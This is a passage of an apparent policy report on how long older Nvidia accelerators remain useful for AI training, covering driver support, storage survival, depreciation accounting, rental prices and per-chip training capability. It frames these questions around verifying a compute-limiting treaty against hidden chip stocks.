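Nvidia has begun to withdraw this support from Volta, the generation of the V100, and from the two architectures before it. Programmers can't build applications for Volta with version 13.0 of the CUDA Toolkit or any later version, as Nvidia's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support* explains. Version 13.0 came out in August 2025 (Nvidia, *CUDA Toolkit Release Notes*, 2025). The last series of drivers for Volta, branch 580, received an update in June 2026. Nvidia's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions* lists June 2028 as the end of support for that branch, when the V100 will be 11 years old.

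Other software is also dropping support for Volta. Newer versions of cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural-network routines, no longer support it, so PyTorch's developers could not update cuDNN in their CUDA 12.8 builds without dropping the V100, according to PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11*. PyTorch's *Notice* (2026) names version 2.14 as the last with a ready-made build for Volta.

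Ampere chips such as the A100 still have full support. PyTorch is keeping support for them, and Nvidia's notes for a newer driver, *Version 595.91.07(Linux)/596.86(Windows)*, still list them but no longer list Volta. Nvidia doesn't seem to have announced an end date. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to drop CUDA support for Maxwell, Pascal, and Volta GPUs*, Turing, a 2018 architecture, is likely to lose support next. If Nvidia treated Ampere as it has treated Volta, new toolkits would drop it in about 2028 and driver updates would end in about 2031.

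These dates are a poor guide to when a chip stops being useful. Nvidia states that applications built with older toolkits will continue to run on any hardware the driver supports, and an installed driver does not expire. The old PyTorch versions remain available to download. Programmers can also compile newer versions for Volta themselves, and the PyTorch project still runs an automatic check that this works. A team that trained a model on V100s in 2024 could repeat the run in 2034 with the same software, if it had kept a copy and enough of its hardware still worked.

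After support ends, Nvidia stops fixing security holes and making the driver work with new operating systems. That is a serious problem for a cloud company that runs strangers' programs, but less so for an owner that runs only its own. Newly published training code may also rely on routines that don't exist for the old chip. Many advances in algorithms concern the data, the model's design or the training method, and programmers can reproduce those in an old version of PyTorch. Advances that depend on fast routines for a particular chip need more work, and number formats that the hardware lacks will stay slow whatever the software. Old chips therefore need more of engineers' time once support ends, and a state with skilled programmers could keep providing it for longer than most companies would.

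### Switching a stored stock back on

The survival formula can treat years in storage separately from years in use:

S = exp(−hₛtₛ − hᵤtᵤ)

Here hₛ and tₛ are the hazard rate and the years in storage, and hᵤ and tᵤ are the same for use. No one has measured hₛ for accelerators. A value of 1% a year is more than six times the rate Sorensen found for single chips, which leaves some margin for the other parts on a board. At that rate, about 13,600 of 15,000 H100s would still work after ten years in storage, compared with 6,100 after ten years of continuous use at 9%. Many more could fail in a damp storeroom. But a verifier who doesn't know the conditions should assume that the chips were kept dry and that few failed in ten years. Twenty years of dry storage might not destroy many more, although the evidence for that length of time comes from much simpler chips.

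The owner would not know in advance what share of the hardware still worked, either. According to *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, a textbook that uses missiles as its example, stored systems deteriorate without showing it, so only regular tests reveal which ones still work. Servers left untouched for a decade might also go through another period of frequent faults, like the one in new clusters, as weak parts failed once put under load. Technicians would have to find the faults, replace dried-out capacitors and thermal paste, and get power, cooling and the network working together. Programmers would start with software as old as the storage period and have to adapt any newer methods to it.

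These preparations delay a training run but don't permanently reduce what the surviving chips can do. With a stock of 15,000 H100s, they could easily take longer than the two days of training needed to reach the draft treaty's upper limit. Stored chips draw no power, so a verifier relying on electricity use would have little evidence of them before the preparations began.

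## Depreciation schedules and the market price of old chips

Cloud companies often retire accelerators that still work. Google Cloud shut down its last P100s, the Nvidia chips that preceded the V100, in September 2026 after nine years of service. Microsoft's Azure had dropped the V100 a year earlier, after eight years. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) points out that neither company retired the chips because they had stopped working.

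Decisions like these seem to support the second premise of the case for discounting, that surviving chips are not worth running. Investors have argued about this since late 2025 because the largest technology companies' reported profits depend on how long their chips stay useful. Most of the evidence comes from that argument, which is about money, and a state secretly training a forbidden model may not care much about that.

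### One purchase on two schedules

Most companies spread a chip's price over its book life by straight-line depreciation, which makes the expense the same every year:

yearly expense = (purchase price − expected resale value) / book life

Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and its owner expects to get nothing for it at the end.

| | Three-year book life | Six-year book life |
|---|---|---|
| Expense in each of years 1 to 3 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
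| Expense in each of years 4 to 6 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Value in the accounts after three years | $0 | $15,000 |
| Total expense | $30,000 | $30,000 |

Both columns show the same chip and the same total depreciation, but the longer schedule raises the owner's reported profit by $5,000 in each of the first three years and lowers it by $5,000 in each of the next three. A company that buys more chips every year can put off the drop in reported profit for a long time, because the increase from its newer chips outweighs the decrease from its older ones.

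American accounting rules let owners choose the book life of their equipment. According to *Depreciation of GPUs* (Usvyatsky, 2025), book life is management's best judgement of how long the equipment will benefit that particular company, and an auditor has to accept the evidence for it. Usvyatsky quotes a guide from the accounting firm PwC that describes depreciation as "a process of allocation, not of valuation". According to the guide, the useful life of equipment can differ from both its economic life and its physical life. Two companies with identical chips can therefore use different book lives without breaking the rules.

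### What the large owners assume

The biggest buyers of accelerators began depreciating their servers over longer periods in the early 2020s. The Amazon figures below come partly from the *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* in its 2025 annual report. Hudson Labs, a financial research company, extracted the Microsoft and Meta figures from those companies' filings. The range for Alphabet comes from *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026), an article in Fortune. Usvyatsky describes the earlier changes at Amazon and Alphabet.

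| Company | Recent book life of servers | Main changes since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Roughly five or six years | 2022–2024: longer, from a starting point of four years |
| Amazon | Five to six years | By January 2024: from four to six years. January 2025: from six to five for some servers |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most servers | January 2025: up to 5.5 years |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | July 2022: from four to six years |

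On 1 January 2025, Amazon shortened its depreciation schedule and Meta lengthened its own. Amazon's change reduced its net income by $677 million over the first nine months of the year. Meta's added $2.59 billion to its net income for the full year, according to Feeley (2026), in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*. Both companies buy accelerators in enormous numbers, so the two changes cannot both reflect a change in how long the chips last.

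The reasons the companies gave have little to do with wear. Amazon shortened its estimate because technology was developing faster, particularly in AI. Microsoft lengthened its estimate in 2022 partly because better software had made its servers more efficient to operate. Usvyatsky also points out that Amazon and Alphabet lengthened their estimates for servers and network equipment as a class, often in data centres where ordinary processors did most of the computing. The companies kept using the same figures as accelerators took up a growing share of their purchases. A book life of six years may therefore not be a considered judgement about accelerators. Usvyatsky expects companies that still use six years for their GPUs to shorten their estimates, as Amazon did.

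A verifier can infer little from a chip being fully depreciated in its owner's accounts, even about the owner's plans for it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October 2026 that the company would probably keep using its GPUs for a while after fully depreciating them.

### The dispute over two or three years

Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, bases his figure of two or three years on the fact that Nvidia now releases a new architecture about once a year. In November 2025 he estimated that the large cloud companies would understate their depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. That sum is the early-year gap between the two columns of the $30,000 example, added up across all the companies' purchases.

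Nvidia replied in a memo to Wall Street analysts that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because that is how long they have seen chips last and stay in use, according to National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025), a short version of Usvyatsky's analysis. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, added that A100s sold six years earlier were still running at full utilisation.

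Usvyatsky rejects the accusation of fraud, since a company may revise its estimate when new evidence arrives and the revision applies only to future years. She is less sure of the right figure and thinks reasonable people can disagree about it. By the end of 2025, H100 systems in their third year were selling for less than half the price of new ones. In the $30,000 example, the six-year schedule would leave half the price after three years and the three-year schedule would leave nothing, so resale prices fell between the two and don't settle which schedule is right.

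Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates makes the most detailed case for a short life, in an analysis described by Tully. He puts the economic life of AI hardware at about three years. By his figures, an H100 made a $36,000 profit in its second year, a return of 137%, but lost more than $4,400 in its fourth, a return of minus 34%. He accepts that the hardware can physically run much longer. Zeoli's count of the cards that technicians replaced on the Delta supercomputer, under 1% a year, supports this.

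Brightman counts a chip as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers running costs, the cost of capital and a yearly share of the purchase price. That test makes sense for somebody deciding whether to buy an H100, but not for somebody who already has one, because switching the chip off doesn't recover the purchase price. Leaving out the yearly share of that price could reverse the result. If Brightman's percentages are returns on the chip's book value, that value falls from about $26,000 to about $13,000 in two years, or by some $6,700 a year. Without that expense, the fourth year's loss of $4,400 would become a gain of about $2,300, so the owner would keep the chip running despite regretting the purchase.

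### When it pays to switch a chip off

For an owner who already has the chip, economic life depends on a simpler comparison. It pays to keep the chip running as long as

income > power + upkeep + best other use of the power and space

Current prices allow a rough calculation for the A100. SMM, a Chinese company that reports market prices, put the average rent of an 80-gigabyte A100 in the Yangtze River Delta at 6.77 yuan an hour on 9 October 2026 (*A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9*), or $0.97 at seven yuan to the dollar. A server with eight A100s draws at most 6.5 kilowatts, or about 0.8 kilowatts per chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. The calculation also assumes 40% more power for cooling and other overheads, electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, and upkeep at 10 cents an hour.

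| One A100, per hour | |
|---|---|
| Rent | $0.97 |
| Electricity | −$0.11 |
| Upkeep | −$0.10 |
| Left over | $0.76 |

Six years after its release, the A100 rents for more than four times what it costs to run. With the other figures unchanged, it would lose money only if the rent fell by more than three quarters or electricity rose above about 76 cents a kilowatt-hour. A chip that sat idle half the time would still cover its running costs, even if it drew full power throughout.

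The last term in the comparison counts much more heavily against old chips. Nvidia's current racks hold 72 Blackwell chips and draw 120 to 140 kilowatts, so each chip takes about as much power as 2.2 A100s. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, cites figures from the index company Silicon Data that put B200 rents at $5.50 to $5.80 an hour in August 2026. At that rate, one Blackwell chip would bring in about $5.65 an hour, compared with about $2.15 for the 2.2 A100s it displaced. Over a year of constant use the difference is about $30,000, before the cost of buying the new chip. This estimate is rough because the A100 rent comes from China and the B200 rent from an international index. But it shows why an owner short of power might switch off an A100 that still comfortably covers its costs.

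Many owners can't make that exchange. Tom's Hardware explains that older data-centre halls can supply and cool only about 20 kilowatts per rack. That is enough for air-cooled A100 servers, but a Blackwell rack needs about six times as much power, as well as liquid cooling. Without an expensive rebuild, the best alternative may be to leave the hall empty, which would make the last term close to zero. Such halls could be around for a long time. In July 2026 Microsoft lengthened the book life of its data-centre buildings from 15 years to 25, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*.

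The same A100 could thus reach the end of its economic life this year in a modern data hall but stay worth running for years in an old one. An owner can also sell a chip that is no longer profitable to run, so a chip that one company retires may still be used by somebody with cheaper power or more space.

### What happened to rents in 2026

By spring 2026 the price of a one-year H100 contract had risen 40% from its low in October 2025, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry. Customers had also booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Until late 2025 most people in the industry had expected rents for H100s and H200s to fall sharply as Blackwell chips arrived.

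Indices of rental prices rose too. Silicon Data's figures show the H100 climbing from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 in August. In October the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published data from another index company, Ornn, but two news reports of the post give different figures. Asianet Newsable gives a rise since January of 35% for the H100 and 160% for the H200, and adds that every model rented for 9% to 143% more than it would have after a straight-line decline over six years. A second iXBT article, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives rises since January of 54% for the H100, 143% for the H200 and 9% for the A100. Both reports include the figures 9% and 143% but with different meanings, so one report probably attaches them to the wrong measure. In both, even the A100 cost more to rent in October than at the start of the year.

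Silicon Data (2025) describes its A100 and H100 indices as measures of on-demand rental, in which customers pay for computing as they need it. The indices therefore don't track long contracts, whose prices change only at renewal. Prices also fell and rose during the year. Ornn's data show the H100 about 23% below its January level at one point in the first quarter, so calculating its economic life in March would have given a shorter answer than doing so in October.

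Long leases are better evidence, because they commit customers to paying for old chips for years to come. On its earnings call for the second quarter of 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave said it had signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's release. Its chief executive, Mike Intrator, had earlier said that a batch of H100s from an expired contract went straight to a new customer at 95% of the original price. In north-western China, SMM recorded four- to five-year contracts for H100 servers in August 2026, at 75,000 to 76,000 yuan a month. Those contracts run until 2030 or 2031, when the H100 will be eight or nine years old.

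Zuckerberg said on a podcast in October 2026 that an H100 was worth more than a year earlier because computing power was still scarce. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told a conference in Berlin that the working life of the company's GPUs had grown from about four years to eight or more. He attributed this to regular software updates and the growing demands of AI applications, iXBT reported in *Nvidia*.

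### Who gains, and what could reverse it

Almost everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Burry held options that would pay off if Nvidia's shares fell far enough, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, Nvidia And The Next AI Trade* (2026). Nvidia can charge more for a chip if buyers expect it to last, although they will also replace it less often. Meta reports higher profits when it assumes its chips will last longer. CoreWeave has borrowed heavily to buy its chips. In the third quarter of 2026 it paid $846 million in net interest and earned only $207 million in operating income, as IBTimes UK's *I Tried to Warn You All* reports. It would be in serious trouble if lenders decided its older chips were worthless.

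The leases are more convincing than the speeches because a customer who thought the A100 would be useless by 2028 would not agree to pay for it until 2029. Still, one contract could cover a small number of chips at a low price, and Tom's Hardware reports neither the number nor the price. High demand for old chips also does not show that they are good for training. Zuckerberg and Huang were talking about computing in general, and much of the growth in demand during 2026 came from people using finished models. A chip can be well suited to that work even if it is slow at training a large new model.

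The accounting scholar Rajgopal (2026) raises a more basic objection to the companies' accounts in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, arguing that old chips that still work do not prove that the accounting is right or that the investment earns enough. Conversely, the chips would keep working even if Burry turned out to be right about the accounts. Feeley makes a similar point about canals and railways, which lasted for decades after many of their investors had lost their money.

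The high rents of 2026 could easily fall, because they depend on a shortage of new chips and of places to put them. CoreWeave had contracts for 4.2 gigawatts of power at the time of its announcement but only 1.5 gigawatts in operation, so it had good reason to keep its old halls in use. According to Robertson's *Michael Burry vindicated as Nebius stock drops over 17%*, Burry expects production to catch up within two years and cause a glut. New halls with liquid cooling would also make it easier to replace A100s. The founder of one GPU cloud company says the sceptics have been completely wrong from the start. MBI Deep Dives is more cautious and wonders, in *The Shape of Compute Curve*, whether people in the business are giving themselves too much credit.

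*Depreciation* (DSHR's Blog, 2025) cites an estimate that the specialised machines used to mine Bitcoin have an economic life of only 16 months, although their owners depreciate them over five years. Miners compete for a supply of new coins that doesn't grow when their hardware improves, so each more efficient generation of machines cut the income of everyone who hadn't upgraded. Demand for AI computing, by contrast, has grown along with supply. If it stopped growing while more efficient chips kept arriving, old accelerators could lose their commercial value almost as quickly as mining machines.

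So the second premise was mostly false for the A100 in 2026, but it could become true within a few years. A verifier needs to know what would happen to a hidden stock if it does.

### Why a covert owner can ignore the market

A state that trains a forbidden model in secret isn't selling computing power. It doesn't need its chips to earn more than they cost, so long as it wants the model enough to pay the bill, and the bill is small. Reaching the draft treaty's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 200 A100-years. With the same assumptions about power and upkeep as before, the cost is:

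| 10²⁴ FLOP on A100s | |
|---|---|
| Electricity (about 2 gigawatt-hours) | $200,000 |
| Upkeep | $180,000 |
| Total running cost | $380,000 |
| Rent for the same chip time, October 2026 | $1.7 million |

If the rent of an A100 fell to 10 cents an hour, every commercial owner in this example would switch their chips off, since power and upkeep alone come to 21 cents. The covert owner's running cost would still be about $380,000. Even if electricity cost five times as much, the total would be under $1.2 million, and staff salaries could easily exceed that. A training run a hundred times larger would cost about $38 million in power and upkeep, which a small company might not be able to afford but most governments could.

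Companies also retire working chips to free up power for better ones. An agreement that tracked new accelerators would make better chips much harder for a covert owner to get, so the choice would usually be between running the old chips and running nothing. In the switch-off comparison, the best other use of the power and space would therefore be worth very little. Commercial owners with air-cooled halls are already in a similar position, and they have kept their A100s.

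An important exception is a covert site with limited power, either because the local grid is weak or because the owner fears that a larger supply would attract attention. If the owner has both A100s and H100s, the H100s will do more training with the same electricity, so the A100s may stay switched off. The owner then has the same reason as a commercial operator to stop using old chips, except that the aim is more training rather than more income. The A100s would still be a reserve, to replace H100s that failed or to use if more power became available. If the owner had only A100s, there would be no more efficient chips to use instead.

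Some hidden stocks might also belong to owners who want a profit. A company that rented out undeclared chips would have to cover its costs, so a fall in rents could put it out of business. It would probably sell its chips rather than scrap them. Market evidence can therefore help a verifier predict when a private owner will shut down, but it is little help in predicting where the chips will go next.

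High rents also raise the cost of keeping a hidden stock, because the owner gives up the income that idle chips could earn. The 15,000 untraced H100-equivalents in the Plan A example would bring in about $390 million a year at $3 an hour each. They would bring in about $280 million at the Chinese rent that SMM reported in October 2026, which was 87,000 yuan a month for a server of eight H100s. A private company would find it hard to leave such a valuable asset in a warehouse for ten years. It would be tempted to declare the chips so that it could rent them out, or to use them in secret, which requires a power supply that inspectors might notice.

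A government is less likely than a private owner to give in to the temptation of rental income. A country that already spends billions on secret military programmes might consider a few hundred million dollars a year in lost rent a reasonable price for a reserve of computing power. The lost rent also matters most when owners decide whether to declare their chips. Owners who have already hidden chips can't openly rent them out, so that income may no longer be available to them. High rents should therefore reduce the number of chips that private owners hide at the start of an agreement, but do less to bring hidden chips into the open later.

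Resale prices also affect the size of a future stock, because high prices make one expensive to assemble. In September 2026 a seller in China asked 3.4 million yuan, or about $490,000, for one H100 server, as SMM noted in *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*. At the top rent for the same model in the Yangtze River Delta, 85,000 yuan a month, a buyer would need 40 months to earn that back, even with free electricity. SMM warns that one quotation does not establish the market price, but anyone who paid that much would clearly expect the H100 to be useful for several more years.

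A glut would have the opposite effect. Cloud companies that could no longer pay their debts might have to sell tens of thousands of working accelerators at once, and the buyers could be much smaller and less well known than the sellers. Even the V100 still sells. iXBT reports that the version with 32 gigabytes of memory has begun to sell at a premium of about $200 because it can run some medium-sized language models. Lower prices would make it cheaper to stockpile old chips before an agreement takes effect. If prices collapsed, verifiers would therefore have reason to keep counting old chips and to check the ownership records again, since many of the chips would have changed hands.

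## What older generations can still train

The high rents of 2026 show that customers still want old accelerators, but many of those customers only run finished models. The third premise of the case for discounting is that old accelerators cannot train the models that matter, since developers train those on newer generations. But developers might prefer newer chips either because old ones are slower or because old ones cannot do the job at all. Using more chips or taking more time can make up only for the lower speed.

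### Four generations compared

The V100 figures below come from an Nvidia data sheet (2019), and the A100 figures come from another (2021), except for the 4-bit speed, which comes from a third. The H100 figures come from Nvidia's product page. Most of the per-chip figures for the B200 come from Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX B200 180GB 1000W GPU*, and its link speed comes from Nvidia.

| | V100 | A100 | H100 | B200 |
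|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 (announced) |
| 16-bit speed, trillion operations a second | 125 | 312 | 989 | 2,250 |
| 8-bit speed | none | 624 (whole numbers only) | 1,979 | 4,500 |
| 4-bit speed | none | 1,248 (whole numbers only) | none | 9,000 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 16 or 32 | 40 or 80 | 80 | 180 |
| Memory speed, terabytes a second | 0.9 | 2.0 (80 GB version) | 3.35 | 7.7 |
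| Link speed, gigabytes a second | 300 | 600 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Maximum power, watts | 300 | 400 | 700 | 1,000 |

These are "dense" speeds. Nvidia often advertises higher speeds "with sparsity", which assume that a model contains zeros in a regular pattern that the chip can skip. The H100's speeds are half as high without sparsity (Nvidia, 2024). Dense speeds are the relevant ones here because developers rarely train with sparsity.

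At 16-bit precision, one H100 is about 3.2 times as fast as an A100 (989 vs. 312 teraFLOP/s). If the H100 uses 8-bit numbers and the A100 stays at 16, the ratio is about 6.3 (1,979 vs. 312). Part of each new chip's speed gain comes from using more power. Per watt, an H100 does only 1.8 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an A100. A B200 is 18 times as fast as a V100 but does only about five times as much arithmetic per watt.

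The next table shows what these speeds mean for the draft treaty's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming a 90-day run at 50% utilisation. The power column uses the maximum power of eight-chip servers, as listed by IFP, the think tank that puts frontier life at about four years. For the H100, it uses the figure for an H200 server. It adds 40% for cooling and other overheads, as before.

| | Chips needed | Power for the site |
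|---|---|---|
| V100, 16-bit | 2,060 | 1,260 kilowatts |
| A100, 16-bit | 820 | 940 kilowatts |
| H100, 16-bit | 260 | 460 kilowatts |
| H100, 8-bit | 130 | 230 kilowatts |
| B200, 8-bit | 57 | 140 kilowatts |

To do the same training, an owner of V100s needs 36 times as many chips and nine times as much power as an owner of B200s. But the V100 site would draw only about as much power as 700 H100s on the same assumptions, and even a site with 5,000 H100s would not stand out.

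### Fewer bits per number

A number format sets how many bits a chip uses to store each number. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, an 8-bit number 256, and a 4-bit number 16. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, so a chip can process more of them each second, but they are also rounded more coarsely. Training makes many tiny adjustments to a model's parameters (the numbers it learns), and coarse rounding can erase those adjustments. Developers therefore use short formats for most of the multiplication and longer ones for the steps that are sensitive to rounding.

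Training also needs numbers of very different sizes. Floating-point formats handle these like scientific notation, using some bits for a number's size and the rest for its digits. The A100's 8-bit and 4-bit formats hold only whole numbers, which suit finished models much better than training. The V100 is more limited, and its matrix circuits support only an older 16-bit format called FP16, according to a comparison by ALCF (2021), a supercomputing centre at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The A100 also supports BF16, which has fewer digits but covers a much wider range of sizes. Engineers who train in FP16 have to rescale numbers so that small ones don't round to zero. This is inconvenient, but OpenAI was still able to train GPT-3 on V100s.

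An old chip falls further behind when developers move to a shorter number format, because newer chips gain speed from the change and the old one doesn't. The A100's disadvantage would grow to 29-fold against a B200 using 4-bit numbers. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, would widen the gap again. According to Nvidia's preliminary figures, a Rubin chip is 1.8 times as fast as a B200 at 16 bits but 3.9 times as fast at 4 bits. One Rubin chip would equal about 13 A100s using 16-bit numbers, 56 using 8-bit numbers and 112 using 4-bit numbers, with the A100s staying at 16 bits throughout.

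The largest of these ratios matter only if developers can train in 4 bits. IFP reported in December 2025 that 8 bits had become the leading format at frontier companies, though most models that year still used 16. It knew of no flagship model trained in 4 bits. Nvidia's researchers had trained a 12-billion-parameter model that way without much loss of quality, but that is small by current standards. OpenAI used some 4-bit numbers in its GPT-OSS model but mixed them with longer ones, so the training could not use Blackwell's fast 4-bit circuits. According to Epoch AI, past changes of format took three or four years to spread widely.

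Inference has moved to lower-precision formats faster than training has. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* describes 4-bit formats as mainstream for running models on the B200, with almost no loss of accuracy compared with 8 bits. That makes the B200 much better value for a company serving customers, but it doesn't show that 4-bit training works at scale.

### How much of the gain reaches a training run

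Real training runs gain less from a new chip than its peak speed suggests. Even Nvidia projects that H100s train GPT-3 only up to four times as fast as A100s, although their peak arithmetic speed is 6.3 times as high, and its projection also gives the H100s a faster network. A likely reason is that memory speed rose only 1.6-fold and link speed 1.5-fold from the A100 to the H100.

DeepSeek reported training DeepSeek-V3 with 8-bit arithmetic on 2,048 H800s, using about 2.8 million chip-hours over 57 days. The H800 is a version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed but slower links, which Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules. Scher and colleagues put the training at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which works out at 300 trillion operations a second for each chip, or 15% of the H800's 8-bit peak.

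Meta got more from each chip with 16-bit numbers than DeepSeek did with 8-bit ones. It reported 38–43% utilisation on Llama 3, or roughly 400 trillion operations a second per H100. An A100 at 40% utilisation would perform about 125 trillion. On these figures, an H800 running DeepSeek's 8-bit code did the work of about 2.4 A100s, and an H100 in Meta's cluster did the work of 3.2. Both are well below 6.3, the ratio of the H100's peak 8-bit speed to the A100's peak 16-bit speed.

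The comparison is rough. DeepSeek-V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model that sends each piece of text through only a few of its many parts. Such models need a lot of communication between chips, so A100s might also have fallen below 40% on it. DeepSeek's engineers might have got less from the same chips in 16 bits. But the result is a reason for a verifier not to count an A100 as less than a third of an H100 just because the H100 has an 8-bit mode.

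The step from Hopper to Blackwell is harder to judge. Lenovo Press claims that B200s train a very large model three times as fast as H100s. That is more than the 2.3-fold difference in their peak 8-bit speeds, so the claim must include gains from memory, links between chips or a favourable choice of test. IFP estimates that a cluster of H200s would cost about 50% more than a cluster of B300s (an improved B200) with the same total 8-bit speed. If so, a one-generation lag would mainly add cost, and many governments would pay that much extra for something they badly wanted.

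### Memory and links

An old chip could still be useless for a large model if the model didn't fit. During training, a chip has to hold the parameters and also the running totals that the training method uses to adjust them. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so one copy needs

175 × 10⁹ × 16 bytes = 2.8 terabytes

No chip in the comparison has that much memory, so developers split each copy across many chips. One copy would need at least 88 V100s with 32 gigabytes each, 35 A100s or H100s with 80 gigabytes each, or 16 B200s. Actual training runs need more chips because they also store intermediate results.

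The chips that share a copy of a model constantly exchange data, and the connections within a server are much faster than those between servers. In Nvidia's eight-chip B200 server, the internal links carry 14.4 terabytes a second in total, while the network connections to other servers carry 0.8, one-eighteenth as much. A copy of GPT-3 would take up two B200 servers, five A100 servers or eleven V100 servers. The more servers a copy spans, the more of its traffic crosses the slower network, and the longer the chips wait for data.

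Older chips have more link capacity for each operation they perform, because Nvidia has increased arithmetic speed faster than link speed. For every trillion 16-bit operations, a V100's links can carry 2.4 gigabytes, an A100's 1.9, an H100's 0.9 and a B200's 0.8. A slower chip also spends longer on its arithmetic, which leaves more time for data to arrive. Old chips therefore don't always have lower utilisation, although they probably will when a large model is spread over many small servers.

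Lower utilisation lengthens a run but doesn't prevent it. The thousand A100s that reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 74 days at 50% utilisation would need 148 days at 25% and about a year at 10%. Older accelerators also don't suddenly become useless at a particular model size. If a model is slightly too big for their memory, engineers can keep some of its data in the servers' ordinary memory, which is slower, or train a smaller model on more text.

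Newer systems can link far more chips at full speed. NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, joins 72 Blackwell chips, compared with eight H200s in a standard server. IFP finds that this matters mainly for running certain large models and that most training doesn't need so many chips linked this way.

### Where age becomes a severe handicap

The limits of older chips are clearest in very large training runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), analyses 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and 2025. The fastest in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 H100s and H200s drawing about 300 megawatts. Matching its 16-bit speed with A100s would take about 640,000 chips and more than 700 megawatts.

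A smaller stock would have to run for much longer. The 15,000 untraced H100-equivalents in the Plan A example would amount to about 47,500 A100s, which would need 3.7 years to repeat a run that took Colossus 100 days, even if none failed. Runs much longer than a year are unlikely under current conditions, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. A covert owner who can't get newer chips has less reason to stop early, but would still be at a disadvantage, because the run would finish with algorithms nearly four years old. A run of that size would therefore be nearly infeasible with this stock.

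Reinforcement learning is also hard to run on older chips. In this stage of training, a model makes many attempts at a task, such as a mathematical proof, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. The model writes each attempt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The chips have to read the model's parameters from memory for every token, so memory speed usually limits how fast the model can write. An A100 reads its memory at about a quarter of a B200's speed, and a V100 at about an eighth.

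Extra chips let the model make more attempts at once, but they do much less to speed up any single attempt. Suppose each of 1,000 rounds of training has to wait for an attempt 100,000 tokens long. The total wait is 23 days at 50 tokens a second and 116 days at 10 tokens a second, however many attempts run at once. Developers can shorten the wait by starting new attempts before the slowest ones finish, but each long attempt will still be slow on old chips.

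The largest figures for Blackwell's advantage exaggerate this problem. Nvidia has claimed that Blackwell runs a large model 30 times as fast as the H200 when users want quick answers. IFP reports that in Nvidia's own tests, the advantage falls to five times when slow answers are acceptable. In reinforcement learning, no user is waiting for a reply, so it can often use the slower setting. Old chips can also store a model's parameters in fewer bits than they use for arithmetic, which reduces the amount of data they have to read. IFP describes H200s running 4-bit models this way and doing the arithmetic in 8 bits.

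### How long a generation stays at the frontier

Epoch AI measures a chip's frontier life from its release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. It counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. For five designs released since the V100, the median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. That median agrees with the four years that IFP gives. Older designs had a median of 2.6 years.

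Five designs are a small sample, and the method has biases in both directions. Developers often publish a model weeks or months after training it, which makes frontier life look slightly too long. But Epoch AI leaves out any design that appeared in a frontier run during the previous seven months, because developers may use it again. Long-lived designs still in use therefore don't count yet, which could make the median too short.

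As of December 2025, Hopper chips supplied most of the computing power in 18 of the 20 largest publicly documented clusters, including the top seven, according to IFP. IFP knew of no published model trained on Blackwell, though it estimated that Blackwell chips already made up almost two thirds of the two generations' combined computing power. It expected developers to keep using Hopper for frontier training throughout 2026, but thought later generations might be useful at the frontier for less time because Nvidia now releases a new one about every year.

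The H100 came out in 2022, so the forecast can be tested in 2026, but public evidence is too thin to settle it. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) examined nearly 4,000 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found no indication of the training hardware for at least 40% of them. Companies that keep their models private disclose even less. Ríos and colleagues cite reports that DeepSeek trained its V4 model on a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips, but don't say which Nvidia generation it used. If some developers trained frontier models on Hopper in 2026, outsiders might not know.

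### Leaving the frontier and losing the ability to train

A generation of chips can fall behind the frontier without getting any worse. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year, with faster chips and the use of more chips each contributing 1.6-fold. At that rate, a leading cluster without upgrades would have less than 3% of the new leader's speed after four years. Even if chips had stopped improving on the day it opened, it would have fallen to about 15% because its rivals had bought more chips.

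An old cluster can still do everything it did when new, if it still works and its owner has kept the software. In January 2019 the fastest system in the same study was Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 27,648 V100s. At 50% utilisation, that many V100s could repeat GPT-3's training, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, in two days and reach the draft treaty's upper limit in a week. Scientists used Summit mainly for research, and its network might not have supported 50% utilisation for a large language model. At 10%, reaching the limit would take about a month.

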